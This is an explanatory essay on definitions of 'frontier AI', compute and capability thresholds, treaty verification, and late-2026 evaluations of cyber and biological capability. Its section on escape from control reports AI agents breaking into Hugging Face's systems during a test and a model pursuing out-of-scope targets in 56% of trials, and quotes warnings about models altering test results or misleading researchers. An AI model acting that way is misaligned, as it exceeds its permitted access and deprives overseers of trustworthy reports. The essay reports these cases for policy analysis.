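# What "frontier AI" means: dangerous-capability thresholds, the most capable models, and what each definition does to verification

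## What are the two meanings of "frontier AI"?

"Frontier AI" is the usual term among policymakers and AI risk researchers for the most advanced general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, rather than do one fixed job. The term caught on in 2023, when researchers, AI companies and the British government adopted it. Governments now write rules about frontier AI, and some researchers want treaties about it. But some people use the term to mean the best models that currently exist, while others mean any model capable enough to do great harm, however it compares with other models.

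"Frontier AI" sometimes refers to the most capable models at a given time and sometimes to models above some threshold of capability, regardless of what other models can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) draws this distinction. The paper examines how governments could check one another's compliance with a treaty, and was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. It says its analysis applies to both meanings, but that verification will probably be "much easier if only the most capable AI systems are of concern". An appendix explains that whoever has the most computing power tends to keep the most capable models, so inspectors may need to watch only a few big players.

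### The relative and the absolute definition

Under the relative definition, frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI once enough better ones appear.

Under the absolute definition, frontier AI means any model above a set level of dangerous capability, regardless of what other models can do. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe, large-scale harm, such as the ability to give major help with a biological weapon. A model that qualifies remains frontier AI as long as the level doesn't change.

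Versions of the relative definition differ mainly in how far a model can trail the leader and still count as frontier. The strictest is in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which requires a model to match or exceed today's most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. According to the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, so a one-year margin would include the best of them and the strictest definition would exclude them.

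The best-known absolute definition, from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The paper concedes that the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" is unclear. It deliberately excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues' definition also leaves out dangerous narrow models, but for a different reason, since a model trained on specialised data might score poorly on general tests and still be dangerous in one field.

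The two meanings are easy to conflate. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) adopts a relative definition and then lists the one from Anderljung and colleagues as similar. Conflating them did little harm while the most capable models were also the only ones that could plausibly be dangerous. More recently, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) combines the two meanings by describing frontier models as those that are at the edge of current capability and may also pose major risks. In its description, the boundary shifts with technical progress.

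The two definitions give different answers in two of the four possible cases.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Among the most capable** | *Frontier under both definitions.* Several models of 2025, on the day of their release: their developers could not rule out that they would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon | *Frontier under the relative definition only.* The leading models of late 2022, when ChatGPT came out |
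| **Not among the most capable** | *Frontier under the absolute definition only.* The same models of 2025, now that better ones exist | *Frontier under neither.* Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta that runs on a laptop |

The left-hand column lists the same models twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Those models were leaders at the time. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol held the top three places on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the older models had lost the lead without changing. It is uncertain whether the older models belong in the "dangerous" column at all, because failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence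 than finding one. But the absolute definition has to place them somewhere, and a cautious regulator would place them in that column.

Bengio and colleagues recall that the leading models of late 2022 could not reliably write working software from a simple prompt or answer PhD-level science questions. Those models were the frontier of their day, but it is hard to see them as a threat to global security.

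### How developers make and run a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the model's errors on an enormous quantity of text, images or other data. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Inference is the running of the finished model each time someone gives it a task. In recent years, developers have also improved results considerably by letting models work through a problem at length before answering, which takes more computing during inference.

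The work runs on AI chips, processors specialised for training and running AI models. Some data centres hold large numbers of these chips, but most have few or none. Nvidia's H100 chip is a common unit for measuring computing capacity. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

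Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which is a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the compute for the whole run.

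Engineers can also estimate the figure from the other end, with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to Llama 3.2 1B, whose one billion parameters and nine trillion tokens give 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. About 290 A100s running at full speed could do that in a week. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some nine thousand times as much as Llama 3.2 1B, and lists it as the largest known training run.

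"Known" matters because bigger training runs may well have taken place without a public compute estimate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for training-compute estimates for 27 closed systems and found none for 19, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and give customers remote access, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove the model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them. Scher and Thiergart point out that a personal laptop can already run small models, and that if a small model ever posed a catastrophic risk, governments might have to monitor computing on that scale.

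### Verification between states that distrust each other

Verification means checking that another party keeps to an agreed rule, usually by detecting violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of things about AI that could need checking includes how much computing power a developer has, where the chips are, what the developer uses them for, and whether it ran the safety tests it promised.

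Scher and Thiergart suggest that readers picture the United States and China, each trying to confirm that the other is honouring an agreement on AI development. The likely cheat is then a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. Its declarations are still useful because inspectors can test them. For example, a state might declare how many AI chips it has and where they are, and inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of them. The method has to make it hard for the state to lie without getting caught.

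Scher and Thiergart would like verification and enforcement to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Detection need not be perfect, and they think weaker measures can still be worth having, especially in combination. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about a state's computers, such as their location or capacity, could reveal strategic secrets, and some governments may resist inspection for that reason.

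### Why rules rely on stand-ins

Both definitions depend on what a model can do, which nobody can test before the model exists. To apply the absolute definition in advance, a regulator would have to know whether a planned model will cross the capability threshold, and developers often cannot tell. Bengio and colleagues describe abilities that appear during training without anyone foreseeing them, and that would be hard to forecast even with full knowledge of the training plan. The relative definition is harder still to apply in advance, because a model's rank also depends on other developers' work. A developer may start training what would be the world's best model and finish after competitors have released better ones.

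A rule that applies before or during training therefore needs something officials can measure at that point, and most lawmakers have chosen training compute. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute generally brings more capability, that a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and that an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges these practical advantages but advises against using compute alone. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and training compute does not measure how widely people use the model.

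A compute threshold can stand in for either definition, depending on how lawmakers set it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Because that number is fixed, it is a rough substitute for the absolute definition. A frontier-connected threshold, which lawmakers would set at a fraction of the largest training run so far, is a substitute for the relative one. If the fraction were one tenth, with Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run grew at that rate, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later. A model just above the old threshold would then be well below the new one, even though its abilities had not changed.

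*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists training compute as one of several competing definitions of frontier AI. Compute is better treated as a proxy, because training a model with more of it does not always make the model more dangerous or more capable than others. For example, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

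Researchers also disagree about which operations to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Two years later Brundage and colleagues judged that reinforcement learning (training by reward, after pre-training) and inference (running the model) had both grown as a share of compute, which makes a pre-training figure a poorer guide than it was. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold rules and found that all of them depend on training compute and none imposes obligations based on inference.

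An inspector working under an AI treaty would probably count chips and operations whichever definition the negotiators had in mind. Under the relative definition, the inspector would look for anyone with enough computing power to match the leaders. The absolute definition would extend the search to every model as capable as the worrying ones of 2025, whoever trains it and wherever it runs.

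## Why did researchers define frontier AI in both ways?

The two definitions came from overlapping groups of researchers. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) gave a relative definition, and in July *Frontier AI Regulation* gave the best-known absolute one. Both papers were about models that might do severe harm, and seven people co-wrote both, including Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung and Jess Whittlestone. Anderljung and three of his co-authors on the July paper also worked on the 2026 auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues, which uses a relative definition.

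### From danger to rank

*Frontier AI Regulation* proposes safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for developers of very capable general-purpose models. Its argument about which models to cover runs roughly as follows:

1. The rules should cover general-purpose models with capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk.
2. Many of the rules have to apply before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities, so they should also cover models that *could* have them.
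3. No model in public use in mid-2023 appeared to have them.
4. Nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first to have them, and the models of 2023 were already very able.
5. Regulators should therefore assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art models could have them.

The paper discusses only danger before its conclusion, which presents selecting the most capable models as "one approach" to identifying those that might be dangerous.

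The definition includes the word "could" because one of the proposed standards is a thorough risk assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities. If the rules covered only models already known to be dangerous, developers would not have to test a model until its dangers were known.

The claim that nobody can predict the first dangerous model rests partly on how abilities develop during training. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Critics reply that many of these jumps result from how the tests are scored. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer shows no progress until the model gets every step right, while a test with partial credit might show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues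 answer that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that researchers often don't know in advance which partial-credit score would predict them. That seems right for dangerous capabilities, because instructions for a weapon may be useless even when they are nearly correct, and a regulator needs to know when they will start to work.

A model's abilities can also improve after release, even if the model itself doesn't change. For example, users discovered that they could get better answers just by asking a model to reason step by step. A developer that tests a model carefully may therefore still miss a dangerous ability.

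If capability is simplified to a single number and every model in use is safe, the absolute definition of frontier AI, based on danger, leads to the relative one, based on rank. Let D be the unknown level at which a model becomes dangerous, and B the level of the best model in use. Because the models in use are safe, D is higher than B, so a new model can be dangerous only if its level is above B. Regulators can therefore ignore models up to B and concentrate on those that would beat the current best.

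If someone finds a dangerous model at level F, D can't be higher than F, so every model at F or above is dangerous, however high B has risen since. *Frontier AI Regulation* treats rank as a temporary stand-in for danger. It expects that once dangerous systems have been found, regulators will be able to identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance".

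The stand-in works only as long as the best models in use remain safe. In 2025, developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons, so regulators could no longer assume that every model less capable than the current leader was harmless.

The paper also suggests starting with training compute to identify a state-of-the-art model before it exists. A footnote proposes a threshold higher than the compute used to train any model by then, and estimates this threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice, then, compute was a proxy for how a model's capabilities would rank against those of other models, and that rank was a proxy for danger. Either proxy could fail without the other failing.

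Some of the authors would have preferred a relative definition, in which frontier AI development means work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance by training a model with more compute than existing systems used. A regulator could then tell who falls under the rules without first estimating how likely a model is to be dangerous. The paper gives the need for that estimate as the main weakness of the definition it adopted.

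### Definitions by rank

Shevlane and colleagues loosely defined a frontier model as one that meets two conditions. It has to be close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and it has to differ from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. The first condition matters because a more capable model is good at more kinds of task, which creates more opportunities for harm. It also matters because very large-scale harm is difficult to cause, and the paper notes that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it. The second condition matters because researchers understand new kinds of model less well. A close copy of a thoroughly studied leading model would therefore not count as frontier, however capable it was. Later definitions mostly dropped this second condition, although it explains why a new model might surprise researchers better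 than its capability ranking does.

Shevlane and colleagues also wrote that extreme risks would be especially concentrated at the frontier "in the near-term", which allows for the risks spreading to other models later.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only future models, because no existing model exceeds the best one. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, reported that some industry figures were indeed claiming that no model then in use counted as frontier.

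The British government, which was preparing an international AI safety summit for that November, chose slightly wider wording. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit*, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models, and said this built on definitions that companies and civil society already used. Adding "match" meant that the definition included the leading models that already existed. The government's October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) as examples.

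Britain had also started from danger. The introduction said that the summit would choose which systems to discuss by the risks they might pose, and that the most dangerous capabilities were at the frontier of general-purpose AI and in some narrow systems. A diagram in the October paper puts frontier AI in scope, along with narrow AI that has dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It leaves out low-risk narrow systems and "sub-frontier foundation models". (A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.) The organisers included narrow systems if they were dangerous, but general-purpose systems only if they were among the most capable. A general-purpose model that had fallen behind was therefore out of scope even if it was dangerous. This was a reasonable shortcut in 2023 but would be a strange rule now.

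The British wording spread quickly. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted a version of it in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration also mentions narrow AI that could cause harm. The safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit used nearly the same definition but applied it to "models or systems", according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board took its definition from the October 2023 paper, which it credits in a note.

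But the phrase "today's most advanced models" is ambiguous. If "today" means the day of publication, the British definition sets a fixed threshold at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and every later model that reaches it is frontier AI. If "today" means the day someone reads the definition, GPT-4 stopped being frontier AI long ago. Most people seem to read it the second way, and the UN board's decision to repeat the phrase for a later year makes little sense under the first reading.

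Other documents have fixed the date of comparison by naming a model. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), several companies made commitments in July 2023 about testing and public reporting for models more powerful than GPT-4 or other models of the time. Such a threshold is relative at first, but it comes to look absolute because it stays fixed as the field advances. This one reflects the most capable models of July 2023, and nobody had found that models became dangerous at that level.

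The Frontier Model Forum has since replaced its original wording. Its *Our mission* page explains that the new definition, with its twelve-month margin, is deliberately wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations can contribute to the Forum's work. A model can also qualify by outperforming others on "high-risk capability assessments" instead of ordinary benchmarks, so the Forum could count a model as frontier for being unusually good at something dangerous. This test still compares models with each other, so the best model in a group would pass even if the whole group were harmless.

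Recent papers still use "frontier AI" in different ways. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reserves the term for models at or near the state of the art and covers the consequences of wide deployment under a separate heading. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes models that lead in a specialised field, and lets the boundary shift when people give a model new tools or permissions.

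### Requiring both conditions

Some definitions of frontier AI require both high rank and danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) examines how institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy could govern AI. It defines frontier AI as foundation models that have the largest training compute yet and may pose significant risks to national security. Very few models meet both conditions, and Belfield expects that international governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

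The drawback is that a model can leave the group for reasons unrelated to its safety. It might turn out to be safe, which is a good reason to stop regulating it, but it would also leave if another developer carried out a larger training run, which has no bearing on its safety. A dangerous model trained with relatively little compute would never be in the group at all. Belfield acknowledges that this approach assumes progress will continue to depend heavily on compute, and says the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed that.

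A regulator could instead treat either condition as sufficient, as the organisers of the British summit did when they added dangerous narrow systems to the agenda. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks. A system that met any of them would be covered. They point out that people differ in which mistakes they can tolerate. Those who worry most about burdening harmless companies will want to require both conditions, while those more worried about missing a dangerous model will want either to be enough.

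### The case for the relative definition

A regulator who uses the relative definition doesn't have to decide which harms count as severe or how much help with a weapon is too much. Governments that distrust each other would probably struggle to agree on those limits, but they can more easily agree that a handful of models are currently the best.

Regulating by comparison has precedents. The Institute for Law and AI compares a relative definition of frontier AI to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves generic drugs, which get a less rigorous review if the manufacturer shows they are similar enough to an approved drug. The parallel is imperfect because the approved drug has already been through a full review, while a new AI model that resembles the current leader has only been shown to resemble something many people use.

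The relative definition can also cover dangers that nobody has thought of, because it applies to whatever the leading models turn out to be able to do, not just to a list of capabilities that people foresaw. If new abilities usually appear first in the most capable models, this is a large advantage and the main reason to keep a relative rule even after regulators have agreed on a list.

Finally, few developers ever come near the state of the art, so a rule for the leaders does not affect universities and start-ups. Maldonado warns in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on relatively benign models, while too narrow a definition would let risky models escape.

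The size of the group isn't guaranteed, though. Brundage and colleagues warn that any definition with a time margin depends on the pace of progress. With their own one-year margin, the bar is roughly last year's top score. When scores hardly change, that bar is just below the current leader and few systems clear it, but when scores rise fast, it is far below the leader and many more may clear it.

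The main counterexample to a relative rule is a dangerous model that others have overtaken. Once enough better models exist, the rule no longer covers a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, even though the model can still give the same guidance. By then, more people can probably get such guidance. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* observed that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. A relative rule with a one-year margin could therefore stop covering a capability at about the time it becomes widely available.

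The relative definition also fails in the other direction, because there is always a most capable model. If all AI development had stopped in 2022, the best models of that year would still be frontier AI today, subject to any duties attached to the term.

### The case for the absolute definition

The absolute definition covers models for the same reason people want to regulate them. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, it makes sense to cover the models that could cause one and leave out the rest, whatever their rankings. An attack planned with an older model is no less harmful because a better model is available. *Frontier AI Regulation* chose the absolute definition for this reason, although some of its authors preferred otherwise.

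AI companies already set thresholds by dangerous capability in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that sets its "High" threshold at capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. The threshold doesn't mention competitors' models, so a model that reached it would need the same safeguards whether it ranked first or tenth in capability.

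Suppose a new model can do something terrible that no test looks for. A definition that covers only models people have found to be dangerous would miss it until somebody used that capability. The relative definition would cover it from the first day. Widening the first definition to models that "could" be dangerous solves the problem in principle, but then the regulator has to decide which models those are. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues' only workable answer was to look at the most capable ones.

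Davies and Birtwistle object to both definitions. In 2023 they argued that a focus on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance, even though some were already doing harm, for example by reproducing biases. They also object that a frontier is always moving, which makes it a poor target for regulation. In their view, risk depends closely on where people use a system, and one far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in a new setting. This is a good argument against having rules only for frontier AI, but a weaker one against having any rules specific to it. *Frontier AI Regulation* says that such rules should be one part of a broader policy.

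Most versions of the absolute definition also cover only general-purpose models, so they exclude narrow systems that can cause similar harm. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper leaves such systems to other laws because their developers usually intend or can foresee the harm and so are easier to hold liable, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may create the same ability without knowing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) similarly separates the two problems, proposing a regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain and separate defences against the misuse of AI tools for biological design.

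A model can also stop counting as frontier AI under the absolute definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* expects this to happen to some models as society's defences improve. For example, attackers can exploit the software flaws a model finds, but defenders can use the same ability to find and repair them first. If defenders have better models and use them in time, an older model that finds the same flaws becomes less dangerous, even though it hasn't changed. Other models therefore matter to some extent under the absolute definition, but only through what people do with them. The release of a better model would not be enough to disqualify an older one, because someone would still have to show that the harm had become harder to cause.

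## When does an AI capability threaten global security?

The absolute definition sets a threshold for dangerous capability, so someone has to decide which abilities count and how much of each is too much. Most useful abilities can also cause harm. Whether such an ability threatens global security depends on how much harm it could cause, how likely that harm is, how much the model adds to what people can already do, and whether anyone could repair the damage.

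*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. In one of its examples, a company that releases a model accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. If the weapon would kill a million people, that increase would amount to 100 expected deaths. A capability that could do as much harm might matter much less if hardly anyone had both the wish and the means to use it. According to the paper, AI companies in 2024 seemed mostly to consider whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so.

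Researchers call a model's contribution to an attack "uplift". A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift, because the attacker could have read the textbook. A model that helps work out why an experiment failed may give a lot, because the attacker would otherwise need an experienced colleague.

Societies deal with many harmful products afterwards, through lawsuits, compensation and recalls, but that wouldn't work for a pandemic or for a dangerous open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues for preventing the severest harms in advance, even if the first thresholds are only "good, not perfect". A new pathogen or a flaw in a widely used program would also affect many countries, which gives governments a reason to care about models trained abroad.

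### The main candidates

Nearly every list of dangerous capabilities includes helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. Making these weapons takes expertise that few people have, and a model can supply some of it. Biological weapons are the greater worry because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the original attack. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that an attacker with a model's advice must still get into a laboratory and obtain dangerous materials.

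Offensive cyber operations involve finding flaws in software and using them to break in. Because many organisations run the same programs, one unknown flaw can expose many of them at once. A model can also attack many targets at the same time, which a small criminal group can't easily do. Most stolen or damaged data can be replaced at some cost, but an attack on hospitals or the power supply could kill people.

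A model escapes human control when it acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. This takes a tendency to act that way as well as the ability, so a test of ability alone can't measure the risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats strong hacking skills as dangerous because criminals could use them or the model could use them without permission. Something like the latter had already happened on a small scale when OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulated version of the test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of trials, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

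Automated AI research could threaten security indirectly, by bringing all the other capabilities sooner, perhaps before anyone has prepared for them. A model that does research could also do it badly on purpose. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model might alter test results or mislead researchers about their experiments, and so weaken the safety measures for later models.

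Large-scale persuasion is the disputed case. Raman and colleagues compared the policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that only some of them considered it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories, but not persuasion.

Persuasion fits poorly with the other candidates because its harm would probably build up gradually, without a single catastrophe. It is also hard to say how much a model adds to the propaganda and advertising that people already produce. Raman and colleagues include it because they count damage to a society's values and norms as a severe harm. They also include discrimination and economic disruption, and share Davies and Birtwistle's concern about neglecting the harm that AI already does. Leaving persuasion out seems reasonable for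 a treaty meant to prevent sudden catastrophes. But a model that could reliably talk its own operators into disabling its safeguards would belong under escape from control.

### Three kinds of threshold

A list of capabilities doesn't specify how much of each is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for deciding this, and argue that each serves a different purpose.

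| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measures** | Operations used in training | What the model can do | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| **Example** | 10²⁵ FLOP, in the EU's AI Act | Meaningful help for novices who want to make a known biological weapon | In US aviation, at most one failure that prevents a safe landing per billion flight-hours |
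| **Best use** | Choosing which models to examine | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards | Helping to decide where capability thresholds should be |
| **Main weakness** | A very imperfect guide to risk | Ignores attackers and defences | Estimates for AI are unreliable |

Risk thresholds are common in other dangerous industries. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below one in a million. Between those figures, the operator has to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

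In principle a risk threshold is the best of the three, because it measures what people care about. It also lets a company compare dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths. Without one, the company might be strict about biology and lax about hacking without noticing. But nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as confidently as engineers can estimate risk in aviation. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then relying on the capability thresholds for decisions.

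Doing this takes three steps. A regulator or company first chooses a limit on risk, then works out how a capability could lead to harm, and finally looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A very simple version of the second step, for a biological weapon, might be:

extra deaths per year = attempts per year × extra chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a weapon, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and that each success kills 10,000 people. The model would then cause 10 × 0.009 × 10,000 = 900 extra expected deaths a year. If the limit were 100 extra expected deaths a year, the capability threshold would be an increase of 0.1 percentage points in each group's chance of success. This model's increase of 0.9 points is well past that.

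A real calculation would include many more routes to harm, and experts would disagree about nearly every number. The exercise is still useful because people have to state their assumptions. Someone who thinks the threshold is too strict has to say whether they expect fewer attempts, less uplift or fewer deaths.

### A biological threshold in detail

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is an example of a published capability threshold. In the version the Frontier Model Forum reproduced in May 2025, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what a novice could manage with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

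A model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches the threshold if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human involvement.

Other companies make similar comparisons with different details. For its 2025 threshold, Anthropic considered attackers with a basic scientific education, money and up to a year to work, and compared a model's help with the online resources available in 2023. For its threshold, Amazon compared a model's help with other publicly available research and tools, not tied to a particular year.

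The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Suppose that 1% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 10% with a model already on sale, and 12% with a new model. The new model adds eleven percentage points compared with 2021, but only two compared with the model already on sale. By the second measure it might pass as harmless, even though it is the most dangerous model available. If the baseline is updated as new models go on sale, a threshold that looks absolute becomes partly relative, because the verdict on one model depends on what other models can do.

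The Frontier Model Forum recognises this problem, but notes that a fixed year may also become a poor guide as the wider risks change. The fixed year seems better for deciding whether a model is dangerous. The moving baseline shows only whether withholding that particular model would make much difference.

Developers can check whether a model has crossed the threshold by running an uplift study, in which people attempt relevant tasks with and without the model. They can also test the model directly on the steps that usually stop an attacker, such as acquiring materials or fixing a failed protocol. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on any single test and says it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

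### Where models stood in late 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its models had crossed several of its thresholds. It rated both GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra, unlike Sol, also reached High in AI self-improvement, the first model OpenAI had released to do so.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached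 this level. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model had.

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra is stronger than what developers had about their 2025 models. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All of them were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

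Outside testers also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so someone who thinks "hardened targets" should mean the very best-defended systems could dispute the Critical rating.

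The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a different kind of test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, an earlier test network that was small, weakly defended and built with a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route.

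The network had separate areas for general business, management and research. Its internal traffic was encrypted or signed, and software monitored individual machines for attacks. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. AISI told it to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research area's main administrator account and gave it no other guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

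| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

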